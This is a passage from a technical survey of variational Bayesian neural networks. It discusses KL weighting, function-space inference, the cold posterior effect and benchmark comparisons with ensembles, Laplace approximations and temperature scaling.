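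where $t$ is the sum of the squared features over all training examples. The features are scaled so that $t$ stays near $N$ for any $D$. With 20 examples and $s = 0.1$, $\sigma^2$ is 0.34 for 1,024 features and 0.998 for a million.

Multiplying the likelihood term by $D/N$ cancels the dependence on $D$, so in this example $\sigma^2$ is 0.0099 for any number of features. The rescaled objective is called the data-emphasised ELBO, and it is equivalent to weighting the KL term by $\beta = N/D$.

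Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 28.6% test accuracy with the ordinary ELBO and 87.3% with the weighted version. The network has about 23.5 million weights, which makes $\beta$ roughly 0.00004. The ordinary ELBO was higher for the poor solution than for the good one over a range of prior variances, so better optimisation would not have helped.

With the new weight, the conversion between weight decay and prior width becomes

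$$\sigma_p^2 = \frac{\beta}{N\lambda} = \frac{1}{D\lambda}.$$

The expression now depends on the number of weights instead of the number of examples, so a prior of fixed width no longer loses influence as the dataset grows.

In practice, the new method shortens tuning. Fine-tuning on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a grid of 36 prior settings and four learning rates took 144 runs and 88.5 hours. The new method updates the prior variances by formula during training, so it had to search only the four learning rates, which took 2.2 hours and gave comparable accuracy. The saving depends on the grid, since an earlier version, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), reported 16 hours for a grid search with the same type of prior.

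Harvey and colleagues argue that the weighted objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence, because a classifier's log-likelihood is never positive and multiplying it by a number above one can only lower it. This holds for every weight above one, so it gives no reason to choose $D/N$. The argument also does not carry over to regression, where log densities can be positive. Zhang and Randrianarisoa place the weight $D/N$ in the fourth row of their table, where the mean equals the least-squares prediction. In their linear network, this weight gives too much variance once $N$ reaches $(d+1)^2$.

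The method also makes little use of its distribution over weights. Predictions from the mean weights alone were about as accurate as predictions averaged over ten weight samples, and in the regression test the method underestimated uncertainty far from the data. It seems more useful for choosing weight decay quickly than for measuring uncertainty.

### Measuring the divergence between functions

The KL term penalises changes to weights even if the function stays the same. One can instead compare the distributions over functions that $q$ and the prior produce. If both are defined over the same network's weights, the divergence between these distributions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions. For example, if a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights do not affect the function, so they can have any distribution without adding to the divergence between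 functions.

The divergence between functions equals the largest divergence between their outputs over all finite sets of inputs, which nobody can compute for a real network. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) made two approximations. They replaced the network with a linear function of its weights around their means, which makes the outputs Gaussian, and they took the largest divergence over a few randomly drawn sets of inputs, an estimate they describe as crude. The user can draw these inputs from outside the training data to encourage high uncertainty there. Rudner and colleagues reported better accuracy and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than a range of other methods.

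Their prior still comes from a Gaussian over weights. A Gaussian process, a distribution specified directly over functions, could express beliefs such as smoothness or periodicity. But Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, explain that the KL divergence is usually infinite with such a prior, because a network with finitely many weights can represent only a small subset of all functions, while the Gaussian process spreads its probability over all of them.

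For example, let the prior be a standard Gaussian in the plane and let $q$ vary along only one axis. The KL divergence is then infinite, because it contains the logarithm of the ratio of variances along the other axis, $\log(1/0)$. Cinquin and Bamler make it finite by adding a small constant $\gamma$ to both variances. Here the divergence becomes 1.8 nats for $\gamma = 0.01$ and 6.4 for $\gamma = 0.000001$, so the strength of the regularisation depends on a number that neither the data nor the prior determines. The objective is also no longer a bound on the evidence.

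These methods do not match L2 weight decay. With a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, the penalty on the mean weights is quadratic in the network's outputs at the sampled inputs, so no weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ corresponds to it.

### Training without the KL term

In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) drop the KL term, start $q$ at the prior and minimise only the expected loss by SGD. Noise in the weights usually raises the loss, so one would expect the spreads to shrink to zero.

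In a linear model with more weights than distinct training inputs, training $q$ on the expected loss alone shrinks its variance only in directions where the data constrain the weights. In the regression with ten training points at $x = (1, 1)$, the gradient of the expected loss is zero along $(1, -1)$, so a full-covariance $q$ that starts at the prior keeps the prior's spread there. Its spread along $(1, 1)$ shrinks to zero. The predictive variance is therefore 0 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 2 at $(1, -1)$. The exact posterior gives 0.10 and 2, and the best mean-field approximation gives 0.18 at both.

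Wenger and colleagues prove that, among distributions that minimise the expected loss, gradient descent ends at the one closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For independent Gaussians, the squared distance is the sum of squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when a standard deviation is zero. If the prior has mean zero, the resulting means are the ones an L2 penalty gives in the limit $\lambda \to 0$. The prior's width affects the result only through the starting standard deviations.

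The zero variance at the training inputs is a weakness when labels are noisy, because the method then fits the noise with zero uncertainty. The result also depends on how the program represents the covariance. It holds for a matrix $S$ with covariance $SS^\top$, but not in the same form for the triangular Cholesky factor that much software uses.

In tests with a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the method matched the accuracy of an ordinary network and gave better negative log-likelihood, using about 10% more time and memory. Ensembles were more accurate, but the method gave better uncertainty estimates on images with heavy blur, noise or other corruption. It needed lower learning rates and sometimes a few more epochs. Only the first and last layers were random, so the tests do not show whether the starting spreads would persist through training in a network with a distribution over every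 weight.

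## Cold posteriors and why sharpened posteriors often predict better

Cooling raises the whole posterior to a power above one, which sharpens both the likelihood and the prior, whereas a KL weight below one sharpens only the likelihood. Cooled posteriors often predict better than the posterior given by Bayes' rule, which researchers call the cold posterior effect. If the prior and likelihood were correct and inference were exact, the uncooled posterior should predict best on average, so at least one of these conditions must fail. Researchers have attributed the effect to wrong priors, wrong likelihoods and inexact inference.

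### Cooling leaves the weight decay alone

The cold posterior at temperature $T < 1$ is

$$p_T(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \bigl[\,p(\text{data} \mid w)\,p(w)\,\bigr]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 0.1$, every example counts ten times and the variance of the Gaussian prior shrinks from $\sigma_p^2$ to $\sigma_p^2/10$. Raising a density to a power does not move its peak, so the MAP estimate and the matching L2 coefficient $\lambda = 1/(N\sigma_p^2)$ are the same at every temperature. As $T$ falls to zero, the posterior concentrates at the MAP estimate.

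To approximate the cold posterior with a mean-field Gaussian, take the KL divergence from $q$ to $p_T$, multiply it by $T$ and drop the constants. This leaves

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \sum_j \frac{\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - T\sum_j \log\sigma_j.$$

With a KL weight $\beta$, the objective is instead

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \beta\sum_j \frac{\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \beta\sum_j \log\sigma_j.$$

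The temperature multiplies only the entropy of $q$, the term that increases with the spread of $q$. A KL weight below 1 scales down both the entropy and the L2 penalty, so it also weakens the weight decay. The one-weight regression shows the difference.

| Posterior | Precision from data | Precision from prior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 14 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.258 |
| Cold, $T = 0.1$ | 140 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.082 |
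| KL weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | 140 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.084 |

Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression in general that cooling a mean-field posterior keeps its mean and multiplies every variance by $T$. They therefore prefer cooling to weighting the KL term, which cannot correct the spread without moving the mean. In a neural network, cooling shifts the means somewhat, because the loss is not quadratic and its average over $q$ depends on the spread.

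With a Gaussian prior, weighting the KL term by $\beta$ is equivalent to using temperature $\beta$ and widening the prior variance from $\sigma_p^2$ to $\sigma_p^2/\beta$. For example, a run with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\sigma_p = 0.2$ is a cold posterior at $T = 0.01$ with a prior standard deviation of 2. In normalised layers, the best predictions do not depend on the width of the layer's prior, so a KL weight of $\beta$ and a temperature of $\beta$ give the same best predictions.

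### The 2020 experiments

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of the effect. Earlier papers had used temperatures or KL weights below one without much comment, and in one case the cooling came from a programming mistake.

They used sampling, not variational inference. Their sampler is SGD with momentum plus Gaussian noise at each step, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. They ran it for 1,500 epochs on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with a $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior, batch normalisation and data augmentation, and averaged the predictions of 27 networks saved during the run.

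At $T = 1$ the average reached 88.2% accuracy, while a single network trained with ordinary SGD reached 92.2%. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1. Even at $T = 0.0001$ the average was better than the single network. For a different kind of network, trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

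The comparison with SGD on CIFAR-10 changes the prior as well as the method. SGD used an L2 coefficient of 0.002, which is 100 times the value that matches a $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior at 50,000 examples. But Wenzel and colleagues repeated the temperature sweep for other prior variances, including 0.01, which matches SGD's L2 coefficient. The best temperature was well below one for every variance they tried.

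An inaccurate posterior sampler could also produce a cold posterior effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both predicted best at $T = 1$. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size between 32 and 256 did not remove the effect. Extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks lowered the negative log-likelihood at $T = 1$ from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than with cold posteriors.

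These checks are good but leave some doubt, especially about the film reviews. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that rerunning the published code with its default settings gave 85.5% at $T = 1$, where the original had reported 81%. It also points out that the sampler's finite steps and batch noise should both make the sampled distribution too wide, which cooling would partly correct.

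### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew a ResNet-20's weights from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, each draw assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible prior assumption for an image classifier. The effect also grew with the depth and width of fully connected networks. Changing the prior's scale did not help, but this is a weak test in a batch-normalised network because the prior scales of most layers cannot affect predictions under exact inference.

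In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained by SGD without any penalty to find better priors. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than under a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted better. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a 3 × 3 filter were correlated. They then sampled posteriors under priors with these properties. For filters, they used a Gaussian with covariance $K_{jj'} = e^{-d(j,j')}$, where $d$ is the distance between two positions in the filter. The matching penalty for each filter is $\frac{1}{2N}w^\top K^{-1} w$, an L2 penalty that also discourages neighbouring weights from differing.

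In fully connected networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error at $T = 1$ and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. This is the best evidence that a wrong prior can cause the effect. In convolutional networks, all the priors did about equally well at $T = 1$, but cooling helped the Gaussian priors and hurt the heavy-tailed ones. The heavy-tailed priors therefore removed the effect there only because they made the cold posteriors worse. The correlated prior improved a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 most at low temperatures, which made the effect slightly larger.

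### Curated labels and augmented images

Laurence Aitchison and others have argued that the usual likelihood may be wrong too, because it ignores how people filter, label and clean image data sets before training, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) recount in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. Suppose a data set keeps only images on which five labellers agree. If each labeller independently picks class $y$ with probability $p$, all five do so with probability $p^5$. If we ignore the discarded images, the log-likelihood of each label is then five times what the usual formula gives.

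This would justify a KL weight of 0.2, not a temperature of 0.2, because agreement between labellers gives no information about the weights before training. Odgers and colleagues likewise recommend sharpening only the likelihood when the problem lies in the likelihood.

The evidence for data augmentation is stronger. The table shows four runs, reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, of Wenzel and colleagues' sampler with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Filter response normalisation is a substitute for batch normalisation that treats each image separately.

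| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T = 1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training images were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. Fortuin and colleagues also found that the cold posterior effect almost vanished without augmentation. In Wenzel and colleagues' run without augmentation or batch normalisation, the best cold posterior was 0.7 points more accurate than $T = 1$, with the same negative log-likelihood. These results also count against curated labels as the main cause, since the CIFAR-10 labels are equally curated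 with or without augmentation.

It is less clear why augmentation has this effect. One view is that the extra copies amount to extra data, so the posterior should be narrower than the formula gives with $N$ images. Wenzel and colleagues argue instead that $N$ should stay as it is, because augmented training uses a lower bound on a proper log-likelihood. Training on random copies averages the log-likelihood over the copies of an image, and by Jensen's inequality this average is never larger than the logarithm of the average likelihood. Cheng and colleagues cite a reply by Nabarro and colleagues, *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, in which the cold posterior effect persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. Augmentation clearly matters, but miscounted copies can't be the whole explanation.

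### Sampling the posterior with full batches

The main experiment in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) is the most careful attempt to find out how the uncooled posterior behaves. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and then accepts or rejects its final position. The researchers split the computation of the full-batch gradients across 512 of Google's TPU chips.

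They sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation and ReLU with a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. The prior had variance 1/5, which matches $\lambda = 0.00012$. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each, and kept 240 from each. In total, this took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

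Nobody can prove that such a chain has explored the whole posterior. The usual check compares the variation within chains to the variation between them. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed this check, but some individual weights failed badly. The chains therefore seem to stay in different parts of weight space but agree on predictions, which is enough for this purpose.

The table compares other methods with the sampled posterior. Agreement is the share of test images for which both give the same top class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The first row compares one chain with the other two. The last column gives accuracy on test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

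| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Small-batch sampling (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

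At $T = 1$ the sampled posterior beat the SGD network by six points and slightly beat an ensemble of 50 such networks, so it did well without cooling. Its accuracy is still below the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from a single SGD network with augmentation, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Giving up augmentation to get a clean likelihood may lower accuracy more than exact inference raises it.

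Mean-field inference was the worst of the Bayesian approximations. Its top class differed from the sampled posterior's on 11% of the test images, compared with 8.5% for the ensemble, which involves no explicit posterior. Its predictions were also more confident than the sampled ones, whereas the linear theory predicts that mean-field inference will be too uncertain on familiar inputs. The training recipe may explain this. The means started from an SGD solution, and of three starting values for the spread, the smallest did best on validation data. If the spreads stayed small, the approximation was already similar to a cold posterior.

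The researchers also varied the temperature directly, but only for the film-review network. They ran one chain of 40 samples at each of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10. Accuracy and likelihood were best at $T = 1$, and cooling improved only calibration, and only slightly. For CIFAR-10, the evidence against cold posteriors comes from the good result at $T = 1$ and from the less exact sampler's results in the augmentation table.

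The prior's shape made little difference on the film reviews. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior.

On corrupted images, the sampled posterior was less accurate than the ensemble and even the mean-field network. The researchers reproduced this with a small network on handwritten digits. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to the images, the SGD solution classified nearly 60% correctly and a single posterior sample about 20%. Their explanation is that posterior samples fit the training data less well than an SGD solution does, and that averaging many samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. At $T = 0.001$ the gap to SGD closed, so cooling can help on unfamiliar inputs even when it is unnecessary on familiar ones.

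### The approximation as the cause

For mean-field networks, cooling can help even if the prior and the likelihood are correct. In linear regression, a lower temperature shrinks mean-field inference's excess uncertainty on inputs like the training data. In the two-weight regression with ten training points at (1, 1), the mean-field variance at that input equals the exact variance when $T = 0.52$. With 1,024 tied weights, matching the exact variance requires $T = 0.049$. At the perpendicular input (1, −1), the two-weight approximation is too confident, and only a warm posterior with $T = 11$ matches the exact variance.

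Odgers and colleagues simulated this kind of problem 10,000 times. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field posterior at $T = 1$ had a far worse negative log-likelihood than the MAP estimate, which includes no uncertainty about the weights. Cooling too much was less harmful than cooling too little, because the limit $T = 0$ is the MAP estimate, which has the correct mean.

Odgers and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar inputs need warmer temperatures seems to contradict the noisy-digit experiment because the two used different criteria. They chose the temperature that brings the approximation closest to the exact posterior. On noisy digits, the exact posterior itself predicted badly, so getting closer to it would not have helped.

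Cheng and colleagues tested whether the prior or the approximation matters more in practice. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation, using four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. At the lowest temperature, a Gaussian posterior's standard deviations are about 3,200 times smaller than at $T = 1$, so it is practically a point estimate.

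Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate methods with ordinary SGD and weight decay. Three fit a Gaussian to the weights: Bayes by Backprop, IVON and a linearised Laplace approximation. The other four train a group of networks together and add a force that pushes them apart. Each of these uses either Stein variational gradient descent or a repulsive form of ensemble training, and separates either the networks' weights or their outputs. The researchers averaged results over three random seeds per setting and measured accuracy, negative log-likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

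The prior family hardly mattered. For a given method and data set, the curves for the four priors mostly overlapped at all temperatures. This agrees with earlier mean-field tests by Fortuin and colleagues, who had obtained their gains from heavy-tailed priors by sampling.

The method mattered much more:

- **Mean-field methods** had a pronounced cold posterior effect, and Bayes by Backprop and IVON were the weakest methods overall even at their best temperatures.
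- **The Laplace approximation** had a good negative log-likelihood but poor calibration. Cheng and colleagues call its cold posterior effect pronounced in one place and mixed in another.
- **Groups of networks** often matched or beat SGD. Temperature had little influence on the versions that separate weights and slightly more on those that separate outputs.

All seven methods used the same images and labels, so curated labels alone cannot explain why cooling affected them so differently. The result fits the account of Odgers and colleagues but does not prove it. A method that is barely affected by temperature may still approximate the posterior poorly. An ensemble of independent MAP estimates, for example, would not be affected at all, because the posterior's peak is in the same place at every temperature.

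Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior, so their experiment tested the shape of the priors but not their width. They did limited tuning and chose settings by validation accuracy, which may have hurt the uncertainty scores. They blame this for sudden spikes in the Laplace results. For IVON, they searched over learning rates, learning-rate schedules and batch sizes, but not over the starting value $h_0$, which can strongly affect its accuracy. This may partly explain IVON's low ranking. They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then considering the prior family.

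### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) reports it in Bayesian Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action and the agent uses the uncertainty in those predictions to decide what to explore. This is surprising because cooling might be expected to make the agent overconfident, so that it stops exploring too early.

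They sampled the posterior at temperatures 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 in four simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds each. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game for which they had tuned the settings at $T = 1$. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates also beat the posterior.

Their experiments used no augmentation and no data filtered by labellers, so neither augmentation nor filtering can explain the cold posterior effect there. The Gaussian prior and Gaussian likelihood remain possible causes. The trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace prior, which fits them better, improved performance. Statistical tests rejected both normal and logistic distributions for the prediction errors. Finding a better likelihood is harder than finding a better prior here, because the distribution of the errors depends on the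 rewards, the game and the agent's behaviour.

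## Variational networks tested against simpler methods

Ordinary training with weight decay is simpler than variational training, and its predictions take only one pass through the network. Variational training is therefore worth using only if it gives better accuracy or more useful uncertainty than methods that leave ordinary training unchanged. The evidence that it does is mixed, and much of it depends on how researchers tuned the competing methods.

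### The rivals

The simplest alternative is the MAP network. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by one number before the softmax, often reduces its overconfidence. The number is fitted on validation data after training and is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. Dividing by it never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several such networks, each trained from a different random start. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty. They also give some single-network methods top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods use one pass and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

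The Laplace approximation takes a finished MAP network and puts a Gaussian around it. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the trained weights, the precision matrix is

$$P = N H + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} I = N\,(H + \lambda I).$$

After training, the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ is reused as the prior's contribution to the posterior precision. In the one-weight regression, this gives the exact precision, $14 + 1 = 15$. The reuse makes sense only if $\lambda$ corresponds to a prior, so a coefficient copied from AdamW can't be used this way.

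Inverting $P$ takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, so most software keeps only part of the matrix. In linear regression, keeping only the diagonal gives exactly the mean-field posterior, with the same means and variances $1/P_{jj}$. A diagonal Laplace approximation therefore has the same faults there as mean-field inference.

McInerney and Kallus (2024), in *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid the matrix. They add a small multiple $\kappa$ of the network's own prediction at the input $x_*$ to the log posterior, retrain briefly and measure how far the prediction moves. The shift divided by $\kappa$ approximates the Laplace variance. In the one-weight regression at $x_* = 10$, $\kappa = 0.1$ moves the weight from 1.88 to 1.947 and the prediction from 18.8 to 19.47. Dividing the shift of 0.67 by 0.1 gives the correct variance of 6.67, up to rounding. Where the data tightly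 constrain a prediction, the added term barely moves it. Each input needs its own retraining, although a version that adds the average prediction over many inputs needs only one for all of them.

### Eye scans from two countries

The RETINA benchmark (Band et al., 2021) compared variational networks with most of these alternatives on a medical task. A ResNet-50 was trained to predict from a photograph of the retina whether a patient's diabetic eye disease was serious enough to need a specialist. The training set had 35,126 photographs from the United States, about a fifth of them showing serious disease. One test set had 42,670 more US photographs, and the other had 2,929 from India, which were noisier and taken with different equipment.

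The benchmark also simulates a clinic in which the network refers the scans with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor and classifies the rest. If its uncertainty is useful, performance on the remaining scans should rise as it refers more scans. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in percent, which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen scan with serious disease above a randomly chosen scan without it. Ensembles have three members, and the figures are averages over six random seeds.

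| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Mean-field | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Radial posterior | 83.2 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Rank-one factors | 85.6 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Function-space variational | 88.5 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
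| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 85.4 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

On US scans, dropout did best, and mean-field inference did worse than the MAP network it was meant to improve on. When 70% of the Indian scans were referred, the order reversed. The MAP network ranked its remaining scans hardly better than chance, while the mean-field network scored 93.0.

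Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the US ones, and nearly all of them met the British health service's standard for automated screening. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have accepted the MAP network, even though its most confident predictions on the Indian scans were its least reliable.

The size of the gap depends partly on the score. With 70% referred, 879 Indian scans remain, and each method keeps a different 879. The MAP network gets about 128 of its scans wrong, the deep ensemble 87 and the mean-field network 64. Mean-field inference still clearly wins, but its lead over the MAP network is smaller in accuracy (92.7% against 85.4%) than in the other score (93.0 against 55.4). The MAP network was no more accurate on its most confident predictions than on all the Indian scans (86.2%), so its uncertainty was useless for choosing which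 of these scans to refer.

The result is not evidence that variational inference in general handles a change of country, because the other variational methods in the table also lost much of their AUC. The mean-field network's advantage was in ranking the Indian scans among themselves, not in detecting that they were unfamiliar. When Band and colleagues used the entropy of its predictions to separate Indian scans from US ones, the network scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The MAP network scored 37.6%, which means its predictions were usually more certain for Indian scans than for US ones.

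Another shift in the same benchmark gave the opposite result. Networks trained only on scans with at most moderate disease were tested on 3,524 severe cases. The MAP network classified 74.4% of them correctly, mean-field inference 71.5% and dropout 86.4%. With half of the cases referred, the figures rose to 93.2%, 86.7% and 99.5%, respectively.

The ranking on Indian scans also depended on choices that have little to do with Bayesian inference. Band and colleagues summarised each method by its AUC averaged over all referral rates. When they tuned on US scans alone, the mean-field network scored 88.7 and the radial network 77.7. When they also used 733 Indian scans for tuning, the scores were 84.3 and 91.7. Changing one smoothing constant in the image preprocessing raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4 to 82.2. RETINA is good evidence that a high AUC on familiar data is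 a poor guide to uncertainty on new data, but weak evidence for any particular method.

### Titanium dioxide and small molecules

Farris and colleagues tested their atomic-energy networks on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules. The molecule networks were larger, with 38,105 weights versus 2,642 for the titanium dioxide networks, and learned energies but not forces. The study compared an ensemble of five networks, a mean-field posterior and a radial posterior.

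The table gives errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The last column is the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, which is 1 if the network's uncertainty always rises with its error. The negative log-likelihood can fall below zero because it is computed from probability densities, which can exceed 1.

| Data | Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Negative log-likelihood | Rank correlation |
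|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Mean-field | 21 | 39 | −2.9 | 0.34 |
| | Radial | 21 | 38 | −2.2 | 0.13 |
| | Ensemble | 6 | 9 | −4.2 | 0.30 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth | Mean-field | 54 | 259 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| | Radial | 77 | 466 | 58 | 0.19 |
| | Ensemble | 35 | 291 | −3.3 | 0.45 |
| Organic molecules | Mean-field | 7.7 | 13.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 7.5 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
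| | Ensemble | 7.1 | 15.2 | −4.3 | 0.44 |

On the full titanium dioxide data, the variational networks had more than three times the ensemble's error, so their predictions were poor even apart from their uncertainty estimates. They also took far longer to make predictions.

The variational networks did better than the ensemble on large errors. Both had a lower root-mean-square error on the molecules, and the mean-field network also had a lower one on the reduced set of titanium dioxide data. On that reduced set, the two networks had force errors of 1.65 and 1.43 electronvolts per ångström, against 2.64 for the ensemble. Farris and colleagues credit the regularising effect of the prior.

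On the reduced data, the radial network had the lowest calibration error of the three, 0.05 against 0.20 for the ensemble, so judging by calibration alone would have changed the winner, although the radial network's negative log-likelihood was 58. Its intervals were about right on average, but it made a few enormous errors with tiny stated uncertainty, which barely affect calibration error and greatly worsen the likelihood.

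### Images, tables and adapters

Wenger and colleagues compared their KL-free variational method with temperature scaling, deep ensembles, ordinary variational inference and Laplace approximations. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with five random seeds each. On ordinary test images, only the ensembles lowered the error. Temperature scaling, ensembles and the KL-free method were consistently the best calibrated.

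Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, did about as well on familiar images as learning a distribution over weights. It remained competitive even on heavily corrupted images, where the KL-free method gave better uncertainty estimates than the ensembles.

Another useful test is whether sampling weights improves on using the mean weights of the same variational network. If it does not, variational training has served only as a regulariser. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) reports that sampling generally helped both IVON and a related optimiser, q-VON, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

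*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested transformers on 170 classification tables. These transformers learn from many synthetic data sets and can then read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels.

| Model | Weights used | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Mean | 80.73% | 0.4464 |
| | 1 sample | 80.35% | 0.4558 |
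| | 64 samples | 80.72% | 0.4489 |
| Small | Mean | 81.29% | 0.4463 |
| | 1 sample | 81.25% | 0.4488 |
| | 16 samples | 81.30% | 0.4465 |

Even 64 passes did not improve accuracy or likelihood over one pass with the mean weights, possibly because synthetic training data are practically unlimited and leave little uncertainty about the weights to average over.

In the adapter tests on the language model Llama-3.2, IVON was more accurate, but a Laplace approximation fitted after AdamW training was better calibrated.

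### Priors, tuning and computing time

A test that isolates the effect of the distribution over weights would give both methods the same prior, tuning effort and computing time. These studies mostly fail to match the priors.

In RETINA, Band and colleagues set the prior mean of every weight equal to its posterior mean. The KL term then contains $(\mu - \mu)^2 = 0$ where it would normally contain $\mu^2$, so it no longer penalises the means. They penalised the means with an ordinary L2 term instead and chose its coefficient by search. The mean-field and MAP networks therefore both had a tuned penalty, which makes the comparison fair, and a badly chosen $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior on the means cannot explain why mean-field inference lost on US scans. But the L2 penalty on the means and the KL term on the standard deviations may imply different values of $\sigma_p$, so the training objective may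 not correspond to any single Gaussian prior. They also scaled down the KL term and varied its weight in cycles during training, so RETINA tested a practical recipe more than it tested Bayesian inference.

Farris and colleagues tuned the prior width for each variational network but list no weight decay for the ensemble. For the molecules, the mean-field network's settings ($\sigma_p = 0.169$, noise 0.113, about 5,700 training examples) match an L2 coefficient of

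$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{N\sigma_p^2} = \frac{0.0128}{5{,}700 \times 0.0286} \approx 0.00008$$

for a loss of half the mean squared error. An ensemble trained with the matching penalty would show whether the smaller large errors came from the prior or from the noise in the weights. Without that control, crediting the prior is a guess.

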